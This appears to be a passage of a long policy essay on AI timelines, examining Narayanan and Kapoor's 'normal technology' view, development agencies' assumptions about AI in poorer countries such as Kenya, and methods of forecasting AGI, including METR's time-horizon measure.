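In May 2026, US economic statistics still looked ordinary. Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), asked whether AI was normal and accepted the case for slow effects on work. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, summarises his evidence that economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that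 had seemed vulnerable to automation.

This is good evidence against AI having already caused mass unemployment, but weak evidence about smaller effects. Total employment could rise while firms stopped hiring beginners or while AI slowed wage growth. To separate AI's effect from those of interest rates, trade and other factors, economists need payroll or tax records that track individual workers, preferably linked to the date each employer adopted AI.

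Evidence from individual occupations bears more directly on the question. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years. Narayanan notes that their employment has grown, although they use AI enthusiastically, partly because demand rises when scans become faster and cheaper to read. The evidence on translators is less clear. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor listed them among the few occupations with substantial job losses from AI, but in the 2026 keynote Narayanan described their employment as more or less stable. The two statements might describe different groups or periods. A stable headcount can also hide lower pay or fewer hours, so the example is weaker evidence for gradual change than the keynote suggests.

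In each of these occupations, people still did an essential part of the job. Radiologists do more than read scans, and bank tellers kept their jobs after the cash machine because it couldn't do everything they did. The examples show that automating part of a job need not eliminate it, but they provide little evidence about the effects of a system that can do the whole job.

#### Measuring reliability

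Narayanan's group has also tried to find out why firms use AI less than one would expect from its test scores. In a paper mentioned by the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard, Narayanan, Kapoor and others propose measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might complete the same 70% of tasks on every attempt, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, in which case somebody has to check all its work.

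The group used ten to twelve measures of reliability, covering consistency, robustness to small changes in the surroundings, whether the agent can tell if it has succeeded, and the harm done when it fails. They applied these measures to models that three leading companies released over roughly two years, using two sets of tests. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

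This is a plausible reason why better models had not yet replaced many workers, but it is less useful as a forecast, because two years is a short record and companies had mainly been competing on accuracy. Narayanan hopes that reliability will improve and thinks developers should train agents differently if they are to work alone. If he is right, AI companies could solve at least part of the reliability problem in the laboratory, and a sudden improvement could speed up adoption considerably.

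### What they make of the progress of 2026

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor addressed readers who had become more sympathetic to their theory after a disappointing OpenAI release. They warned that a weak model was no reason to accept the theory, just as a breakthrough would be no reason to reject it. This is consistent, since the theory concerns what happens after the breakthrough, but it means that most AI news can't count against the theory.

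Some evidence could count against the case for gradual change. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) reports no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks and calls the adoption rate a key measure to watch. It also predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The essay concedes that if its view is wrong, it is probably wrong wholesale.

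In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor consider his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One person's record proves little, but it fits the idea that AI's capabilities are easier to predict than their consequences.

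Their treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed somewhat. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main limits on its power lie outside it. In the 2026 keynote Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named self-improvement as a possible cause. Narayanan still thinks one is unlikely to follow from self-improvement alone, and separates four kinds of progress that people tend to merge:

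- AI that builds its own successor;
- AI that resembles people across a range of mental abilities;
- AI that transforms the economy;
- superintelligence.

None of these guarantees another. A system that tries thousands of small design changes and keeps those that work has in some sense improved itself, but researchers have automated such searches for years. Replacing the inventiveness of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide would be much harder, particularly because AI learns best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody knows how to check creativity. Even a superintelligent chemist would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

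In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects down. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the pace of those effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, but they now also want evidence on AI self-improvement. They write that institutions need serious reform, so their use of "normal" does not mean that governments can relax.

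### Where the bottlenecks might give way

Critics can accept the history of electricity but doubt that it applies to AI, because AI can work on the obstacles to its own use, whereas electric motors couldn't help redesign a factory. Besides reliability, Narayanan lists the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation as obstacles. A sufficiently capable system could write the software that connects it to a hospital's records. It could learn unwritten practice as a new employee does, by asking colleagues and watching what they correct. Regulation would remain an obstacle, as would the need for clinical trials and other experiments on people, but a large part of the economy doesn't require licences or trials.

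AI that does whole jobs remotely might not need much adaptation either. Narayanan compares such "drop-in" workers to the generators that factory owners substituted for steam engines, with disappointing results. The comparison works for present agents, which need special tools and supervision, but is much less convincing for a system that can do everything a remote employee can. Such a system would fit into existing offices because they are designed around people, whereas the old factories were designed around steam engines. Firms already know how to hire contractors they never meet. If they hesitated to use AI, new firms staffed by AI could take their customers.

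Narayanan divides software work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can answer for. Coding was perhaps a third of the work. As with AI research, if AI does a share s of a job instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job gets done 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

| Share of the job done by AI | Speed of the whole job |
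|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

AI can therefore improve steadily for years with only modest effects, because people remain the bottleneck, and then have very large effects as it takes over the last few tasks. This account fits the evidence to date as well as Narayanan and Kapoor's theory does. It also restores some of the importance of the strict definition of AGI, because automating the last few tasks has a disproportionately large effect. The calculation leaves out customers, courts and supply chains, which would slow the economy even once AI can do the whole job.

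Faster AI research would bring that point closer, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that research is already speeding up. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that some people expect AI to train a more powerful successor by itself as early as the summer of 2027. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, find empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research but think it is less clear how much this would speed up capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor are most sceptical about the next step, from faster capabilities to faster economic change.

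Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause damage without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Biological attacks still take more than information, but a criminal group can use a new hacking tool on the day it appears, while the hospital it attacks has to find money, choose a supplier and train its staff. The theory that AI will diffuse slowly therefore suggests that cyberattacks are an urgent risk even if mass unemployment is distant.

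### Resilience or restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor propose defending against such threats through resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Against AI-written phishing, for example, they would rely on email filters, safer browsers and trained staff, because a request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. For biological threats, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

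They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on models that anyone can download. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to keep tightening the limits. Relying on a few protected suppliers would also expose everyone to the same flaws. In 2026 they estimated that freely available models were at most a few months behind the best, so restrictions could gain no more time than that. They do not reject every control; they regard export controls on chips as a modest step and think well-run testing before release could give defenders a useful head start.

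A delay of a few months can be useful. If a new model finds thousands of software flaws, companies may be able to repair the worst of them before criminals get the same ability. Amodei's proposed waiting periods are no longer than that. The disagreement is then about whether governments would use the time, and Kapoor and Narayanan are not optimistic about that either. They describe the US government as poor at passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating agencies, the ordinary work that resilience requires.

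They also reject formulas like q × r × H. No record of similar past events exists from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and experts' guesses can differ by factors of ten or more. They prefer robust policies and want strong justification for limits on people's freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor still have to judge probabilities. They sort their proposals by whether each would help in every future. Transparency rules, expertise in government, whistleblower protections and early-warning systems would. Openly released models would help if AI is normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend promoting such models anyway, cautiously and with readiness to change course. That is reasonable only for someone who thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely in the near future.

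### What governments could agree on now

Narayanan and Kapoor's position gives governments plenty to cooperate on, most of it unrelated to the date of AGI. They count both incident reporting and closer international cooperation among the measures that help whatever happens. When many countries rely on the same few models, a flaw discovered in a Canadian hospital may also affect hospitals in Kenya and Japan. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, takes its cases from news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't notice. A shared international reporting system would need a common definition of an incident and legal protection for people who report one.

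Shared standards could cover the reliability of agents, which buyers in small countries can't easily test. Rules for present uses would mostly build on each sector's existing regulation, as aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards. A review in the online law journal Jotwell stresses that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage from AI that exists today.

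They also see no strong reason for countries to race each other into carelessness, because if a government lets companies use unsafe AI, the accidents mainly harm its own citizens. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never had an arms race. They explicitly exclude military AI, so their argument offers little guidance on the subject where governments may most need a treaty.

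An emergency treaty to halt development, or an agency modelled on nuclear inspections, looks much less attractive from this position. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, also reject the nuclear model, which Hassabis and Altman have both invoked. Kapoor and Narayanan think that nuclear controls have worked, at great cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, but that AI has no physical equivalent. Scher and colleagues treat specialised chips as the equivalent in their treaty. Who is right depends partly on whether dangerous models continue to need huge data centres, which inspectors could monitor. If training becomes cheap enough, a treaty that counts chips will fail.

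A state that accepts the gradual view would also have less reason to try to reach AGI first. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan expects the economic rewards to go to countries that put AI to use, regardless of which country builds the best model. The recommended investments are therefore in training, digital records, open government data and reliable electricity. Many of these are scarcest in poorer countries, which could make gradual change there even slower.

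Staying ready to change course requires preparation that Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss at length. If AI research becomes automated, governments might have only a few months to respond, and they can't negotiate inspections and train inspectors in that time. They could study how to verify an agreement and draft its terms before deciding whether to adopt it, even if they believe the treaty will probably never be necessary. That would take a small team and some technical research.

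## What development agencies assume about AI's future

Development agencies mostly plan as if Narayanan and Kapoor were right that change will be gradual, though they seldom argue for that view. In its *World Development Report 2026*, which is about AI in low- and middle-income countries, the World Bank notes that leading AI companies think AGI is close. "Rather than trying to predict whether or when these breakthroughs will happen", the Bank asks how countries can use AI to improve people's lives. Indermit Gill, its chief economist, writes in the foreword that developing economies should "tune out much of this noise".

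A development agency makes assumptions about the future even if it doesn't forecast AGI. A power line or school programme that it approves in 2026 will still be in use in the late 2030s, and the borrower may still be repaying the loan.

### Five reports and how they look ahead

*A matter of choice* is UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report. In the foreword, Achim Steiner, then head of the agency, complains that public debate too often fixates on a distant future, "utopian or dystopian". He doesn't mention AGI. According to IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* (2025), UNDP wants an economy in which people work with AI rather than compete against it, along with modern schools and health systems.

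UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* came out seven months later. Its principal author was Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics, according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025). The title refers to the 19th century, when industrial countries pulled far ahead of the rest. Philip Schellekens (2025), chief economist of UNDP's Asia-Pacific office, begins his slides of the same title with a "humility check on technology forecasts" and recalls Thomas Edison's prediction that films would make books obsolete. This sensible warning applies equally to forecasts of slow change, such as the EU's former belief that AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050.

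UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, projects in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that the AI market will be worth $4.8 trillion. CADE's *UNCTAD report urges inclusive AI development to avoid global divide* gives the year as 2033.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) says that some researchers and entrepreneurs foresee AGI within 5 to 20 years, and it also cites sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor. One of its two sources for the range is from 2023, and counting from that year gives 2028 to 2043. The Bank adds that AGI would require a fundamental rethinking of work, education and the distribution of income, but its recommendations are about using existing AI.

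| Report | How it looks ahead | Capability assumed | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A matter of choice*, UNDP | Today's choices matter more than a distant future; no mention of AGI in the foreword | Tools that can automate some non-routine tasks but work best alongside people | An economy in which people work with AI; better schools and health systems |
| *The Next Great Divergence*, UNDP | Comparison with the 19th century | A new technology on the scale of steam power | Policies to close the gaps between countries |
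| *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, UNCTAD | A $4.8 trillion market by 2033 | AI that affects up to 40% of jobs | Infrastructure, data and skills |
| *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, World Bank | AGI in 5 to 20 years according to some, doubtful according to others | Generative AI, with agents and robots as the frontier | Internet and power, computing, local data, skills |
| *World Development Report 2026*, World Bank | No prediction about AGI; scenarios to 2035 | Agents that carry out tasks in several steps | Adopt existing tools, adapt them to local needs, and build new ones later if at all |

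"General" has another meaning in this literature. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to other inventions, as electricity did. In the World Bank's 2026 list of abbreviations, GPT stands for "general-purpose technology", not for the models behind ChatGPT. AI could be a general-purpose technology without becoming AGI. But the label encourages readers to treat the history of electricity as a guide to AI, a comparison that people with short timelines dispute.

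Narayanan sat on the advisory board for *A matter of choice* and on the academic committee that advised the World Bank in 2026. This may explain part of the resemblance, but advisers don't write the reports, and the Bank also consulted Lan Xue, who sat on Glenn's AGI panel.

### The forecast inside the scenarios

The World Bank forecasts the pace of AI progress in a chapter on jobs and growth. It counts an occupation as exposed if generative AI could in principle do a meaningful part of the work. In its moderate scenario, which it calls the most likely, 2.5% of occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year, and AI affects a quarter of jobs in low- and middle-income countries by 2035. In its advanced scenario, the rate is 10% a year, AI spreads to manual work, and it affects more than half of those jobs by 2035.

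That forecast could hold even if AGI arrives early. Most people in poorer countries do manual work, so a system that could do every desk job would still leave most farming to people. The more important assumption is about the jobs that AI does reach. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and make people more productive in another 16.2%. The figures for high-income countries are 14.2% and 18.7%. (Gill's foreword puts the share of rich-country jobs open to automation at more than a third, which doesn't match the 14.2% figure.) The Bank concludes that developing economies have more to gain from AI than richer ones, and less to fear.

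But the reassuring conclusion depends on AI staying roughly as limited as it is now. AI helps people in the second group of jobs largely because it can do only some of their tasks, and a system that could do the rest as well might replace them. If every job in that group became automatable, the share at risk would be 20.7% in low- and middle-income countries and 32.9% in high-income ones, or about 1.6 times as high in rich countries instead of more than three times. These shares are upper limits, since employers may keep people for legal reasons, because customers trust them, or because low wages make them cheaper than the software.

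The Bank also concludes that adoption will matter more than technical progress. In its fastest adoption scenario, the use of AI in low- and middle-income countries grows nearly twentyfold by 2035, while in its fastest technical scenario exposure grows only fourfold. These multiples don't support the conclusion, because exposure has less room to grow. It starts at roughly a sixth to a fifth of employment, so it could grow only five- or sixfold even if AI could do every job. Use must start below about 5% to grow nearly twentyfold. Adoption and technical progress also affect each other, because firms would adopt a better system sooner.

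### The gaps that agencies want to close

The agencies attribute poorer countries' position mainly to shortages. In 2025 the World Bank grouped these under four headings: connectivity (including electricity), computing, context (local data and languages), and competency (digital skills).

| Measure | High income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users as a share of internet users, April 2025 | Nearly 25% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
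| Share of world capacity in colocation data centres (which rent space to many customers), June 2025 | 77% | 18% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| Median fixed broadband speed in megabits per second, 2024 | 143 | 74 | 24 | 12 |
| Data traffic per person in gigabytes, 2023 | 1,400 | 400 | 100 | 5 to 6 |

The ChatGPT figures in the Bank's 2026 report understate AI use in upper-middle-income countries because most Chinese users use other chatbots. They make use in low-income countries look higher than it is. Only about a quarter of people there are online, so 0.7% of internet users is fewer than two people in every thousand. UNDP gives a higher figure, close to 5% in many low-income countries, but it covers AI tools in general. UNDP also reports that nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries, which is compatible with low rates of use because most of the world's people live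 there too.

Some of the gaps have little to do with AI. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools had no regular electricity in 2024, and 89% of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text, according to the World Bank.

If shortages are the problem, cooperation naturally means supplying what is missing. The World Bank and its partners aim to bring electricity to 300 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. The African Union has jointly financed regional data centres, and the Masakhane project collects recordings and texts in African languages that developers can use to train AI. The Bank also recommends public guarantees and mixed public and private funds for local start-ups. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are probably the cheapest way to transfer AI technology to poorer countries at present.

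Almost none of this depends on when AGI arrives. But supplying what is missing may not close the income gap if growth speeds up more in rich countries. In the Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Take two countries with equal and stable populations, one with a quarter of the other's income. The poorer country would catch up in about 49 years at the rates without AI, and in about 111 years at the rates with AI. "Divergence" is still too strong a word for this scenario, because both countries would be richer than they would have been without AI.

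### Kenya if general systems came soon

Suppose AI could do nearly everything a skilled professional does at a desk by about 2030, and kept getting cheaper. Kenya is a good place to trace the effects because its courts, clinics and small businesses already use AI. In the World Bank's 2026 survey of formal firms with at least five workers, Kenyan firms reported adoption rates similar to American firms'.

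#### Cheap advice where experts are scarce

In a randomised trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who could use the PROMPTS chatbot learned more and sought care more often for themselves and their children. The Kenyan judiciary uses much simpler AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators. The World Bank says this has improved the chances of successful mediation.

A general system could do much more than present tools, such as read a scan or explain a land dispute in the caller's own language. It might also adapt better to local conditions. In Nigeria, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A more capable system could take account of local guidelines and the clinic's stock, if someone gave it that information, which would reduce the need to build a separate model for each country.

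Early AGI would not supply the tests, medicine or electricity needed to act on its advice. Once advice is nearly free, these become the bottleneck, so early AGI would make ordinary infrastructure more valuable. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small-business owners on stock, customers and marketing, but it helped only those whose businesses were already doing well, because they were better at choosing and applying the advice. A better assistant might help the weaker businesses by choosing for them, but it might equally widen the gap if only the stronger businesses had the money to act on what it recommended.

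There is too little evidence on existing tools to settle this. Of 9,762 studies on AI in digital health, the Bank counts 57 that tested tools for frontline care with real patients and staff in poor settings. Only 17 of those measured a causal effect on health, quality of care or efficiency.

#### Services sold abroad

Call centres, bookkeeping and programming have let some developing countries earn foreign currency and create middle-class jobs without building factories. These are also the jobs AI can most easily take over. One large freelance platform reported that the work it sent to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. In South Asia, generative AI has cut monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace.

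Other studies find that AI has had no measurable effect on outsourcing, or has even increased it by making the workers more productive. These findings are reassuring about the AI of the past few years, but less so about artificial general intelligence, because clients could give it the work directly and save the cost of a contractor.

In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance provided 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. In an economy growing at 5% a year, that share is about one percentage point. Kenyan customers buy much of this output, so losing only the exports would reduce growth by less. Kenyans also label data used to train AI, for as little as $1.32 to $2 an hour in 2023, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. That work could disappear too, though losing it would hurt workers less than losing a career in software.

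The date matters more here than for medical advice. If demand for these services faded over 20 years, students could choose other courses and older workers could retire. If it collapsed within three years, recent graduates would have trained for jobs that no longer existed. Few would be insured against this, since social insurance covers only a small share of people in most developing countries.

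#### A few foreign suppliers

The World Bank reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about two-thirds of the world market for cloud computing, and that the United States accounted for about 87% of exports of cloud computing and data storage from 2016 to 2021. A Kenyan ministry that uses a leading chatbot therefore depends on decisions made in another country. In its 2026 report, the Bank advises governments to buy from several countries and to make sure they can replace one supplier without rebuilding the whole system.

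This is good advice at any time, but mistakes would do more harm with a general system. If a chatbot that answers tax questions stops working, people can call the tax office. If AI had taken over most of the office's work, there might be nobody left who could do it. The best system might also not be for sale. Its developer could keep it for its own research, or the developer's government could restrict exports for security reasons, as the United States already does with advanced chips.

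Kenya could protect itself by keeping a working copy of a good open model, which no foreign company could switch off. It would need computers to run the model and people to maintain it, and its system would be older than its competitors'. The Bank recommends a similar approach, in which several countries run open models on shared computers, and regards full national independence in AI as too expensive to work. It also finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, so a country that wants this protection may have to arrange it before knowing whether AGI is coming.

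### Which investments keep their value

| Investment | If general AI arrives around 2030 | If it arrives after 2050 or never |
|---|---|---|
| Rural electricity and internet | Without them, people can't use it | Valuable for many other reasons |
| Reading and arithmetic | Help people to judge advice; effect on wages uncertain | Among the best investments a poor country can make |
| Digital court, land and health records | Any system that works for the government needs them | Better administration straight away |
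| Contracts that make it easy to change supplier | Protection against losing an essential service | Lower prices |
| Shared regional computers that can run open models | Insurance against losing access | Useful, but chips age |
| Cash support for people who lose their income | Urgent | Useful after droughts and recessions |
| Courses in call-centre work and basic coding | Could lose most of their value within a few years | Could lead to middle-class jobs for decades |
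| A national model at the frontier | Too late and too small to compete | Probably still too expensive |

Much of what the agencies already recommend appears in the upper rows, so a short timeline mainly changes the order of their recommendations. Income support and the freedom to change suppliers move up, and training for service exports moves down.

A country can take short timelines seriously and still invest in service exports. Suppose a training centre costs $10 million and brings in $2 million a year. It would bring in $30 million over 15 years, but only $6 million if the market collapsed after three. Ignoring interest, the centre is worth building unless the chance of an early collapse is above 83%, so a ministry that thought the chance was 40% should still build it. The ministry should also prefer short courses and skills that people can use in other jobs, because the average return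 doesn't show what happens to the students if the market collapses.

The World Bank's strategy centres on adapting AI to local conditions, which involves both safe and risky investments. Recordings of people speaking Kikuyu or Luo would be useful for almost any future system. But a model that a government pays to train on those recordings may be obsolete within a year or two if general models learn the languages well enough. A government could reduce this risk by paying for the data first and adapting an existing model cheaply.

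### Whose subject is AGI?

Gill thinks only rich countries should spend time worrying about whether AI will destroy humanity. He writes that poorer countries should ask whether they are about to be late for another technological revolution. He points out that Britain was about four times richer per person than India when the Industrial Revolution began and ten times richer by the end of the 20th century.

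Gill speaks for the World Bank, not for the governments of developing countries. But the Group of 77 asked about technology and financing at the June 2026 UN briefing, which suggests that its members have similar priorities. The World Bank also describes African policymakers as hopeful that AI will improve public services and worried that it will widen the digital divide.

The argument is persuasive about attention but weaker about money. By June 2026, Rwanda was the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries to have published a national AI strategy. When a handful of officials deal with everything digital, a week at a conference on superintelligence leaves them less time for schools without internet access. As for money, five American companies expected to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, but hardly any of that would otherwise have gone to clinics in Kenya.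 Talk of AGI is more likely to waste public money in poor countries if it persuades their governments to compete by building a national model or an oversized data centre, which the Bank warns against.

Gill is less convincing when he treats the danger as a matter for rich countries. If AI escaped human control, the effects would reach beyond the countries that built it. The Bank itself warns that AI-enabled cyberattacks are a particular threat to developing countries, where institutional safeguards are typically weaker.

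A country that ignores negotiations on AGI may also have to follow rules that others wrote. UNCTAD counts 118 countries with no representation in AI governance. The World Bank finds that developing countries are under-represented in initiatives outside the UN, and urges them to join the UN's Global Dialogue and the bodies that write technical standards. Its disagreement with people like Glenn is over whether AGI should be on the agenda.

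The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would restrict some national and regional AI projects, and would use sanctions to bring in reluctant states. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens would need about 6 × 10^20 operations, far below the level at which the treaty requires approval. Most local projects could therefore continue. A national model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens would need about 4 × 10^22 operations, and its developers would have to apply for approval. A regional data centre with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to accept monitoring, even if hospitals used it only to run existing models.

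Kenya might decide that safety justified these limits. It would still have good reason to ask how long approval would take, who would pay for the inspections, and whether countries that gave up building advanced AI would have guaranteed access to existing systems. The negotiating governments would have little reason to raise these questions on Kenya's behalf.

One developing country could not easily speak for the rest, because their interests differ. A halt to AI progress might protect call-centre workers in India and the Philippines for some years, but it would probably hurt Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam, which export equipment for AI, and it would delay better medical advice everywhere. Each government would need to work out its own interests before a negotiation began. A small country could share the cost of this work with its neighbours, for instance through a few specialists at the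 African Union who followed the talks on AGI while national ministries worked on electricity, schools and records.

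## How well forecasts support the dates used in policy

Whether Kenya should build a training centre for service exports depended on how likely AI was to take over the work soon. An official looking for that kind of estimate will find forecasts that put AGI anywhere from 2027 to the next century. The forecasts differ because people define AGI differently and use different methods to estimate the date. Nobody can yet say which method is best, because hardly any of the predicted dates have passed.

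### Surveys of researchers

In expert surveys, AI researchers estimate how likely a milestone is to be reached by given dates, and the organisers report the median answer. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

The gap between the median forecasts of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment time in one place and to the wording of the questions in another. The questionnaire supports the second explanation, since respondents were told in both cases to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Researchers apparently imagine something more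 distant when they think of whole professions than of tasks. At least one of the two medians must therefore be wrong by decades, and the survey doesn't show which. Different phrasing has moved the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stayed the same.

Forecasters also tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked, although the evidence for this comes from a small set of predictions. The 2023 median of 24 years ahead fits this pattern, but the 2022 median of 38 years does not.

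A newer source, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys experts every month alongside "superforecasters", who have strong records on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the April and May 2026 wave, for which the institute set a demanding definition of AGI. Under it, a system on general sale must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

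The institute's headline date of 2050 is the experts' median forecast assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different people. Superforecasters gave a conditional median of 2047.

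Technically, the panellists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute misreported the results of an earlier question of this kind. It had asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose an option sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. A critic explained the mistake in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), and the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question avoids this problem because panellists give an actual probability.

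In 2025 the panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list. The more sceptical quarter had not ruled this out, but it happened 14 years before the deadline.

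### Forecasting platforms

On sites such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability distribution for a question. The site combines the entries and scores forecasters once the answer is known. According to Sarma and colleagues, the combined median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions. Its main weakness in forecasting AGI is that each question needs a checkable answer, so the organisers replace "AGI" with a list of specific tests. These tests set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI do, which makes the forecast date earlier.

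Betting for money adds an incentive to be right but works badly over long periods. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI exists by 2045 costs 50 cents, and a well-informed trader thinks it is worth 60 cents. Buying it in 2026 would give the trader an expected return of under 1% a year. Few people would bother to correct the price, and somebody with a stake in an AI company could manipulate it cheaply.

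### Models based on computing power

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs and projected when AI developers would have enough computing power to match it. The median date was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that analysts who update such models with newer figures get central dates around 2030, because computing power and the efficiency of algorithms have grown faster than Cotra assumed.

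Estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of many thousands, and the effect of an error on the forecast date depends on how fast training computation grows. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, an estimate that is 1,000 times too low makes the forecast date only about four years too early. If computation doubled only every two years, the same error would make the date about twenty years too early. The larger weakness is the assumption that a machine with a brain's computing power could do what a brain does. Nobody has demonstrated this, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic attempt by outsiders to replicate the model or find where it fails.

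### The length of tasks that AI can do

METR's "time horizon" is now probably the most influential measure in the debate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the study that Glenn's panel cited, METR's researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. An invented model might score as follows:

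| Time the task takes an expert | Share of attempts in which the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 75% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% |

The model's 50% horizon is four hours, which means it fails at half of the tasks that take a human programmer four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. It therefore can't be expected to replace a programmer for a morning. On the same curve, its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes.

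From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. It has since risen faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days on a revised set of tasks, or 109 days on the old set. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

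Going from a 40-hour work week to a 2,000-hour work year takes 5.6 doublings. At the current rate, that would take about 20 months from Astra's release in September 2026, or until mid-2028. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take until the end of 2029. So even if progress returned to the slower rate, AI would succeed at half of year-long software tasks within this decade.

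Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated this trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR researcher in March 2026, noted that the historical trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Astra's horizon was about twice that by the autumn. In a survey conducted in April and May, the expert panel expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

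#### How much the measurements can bear

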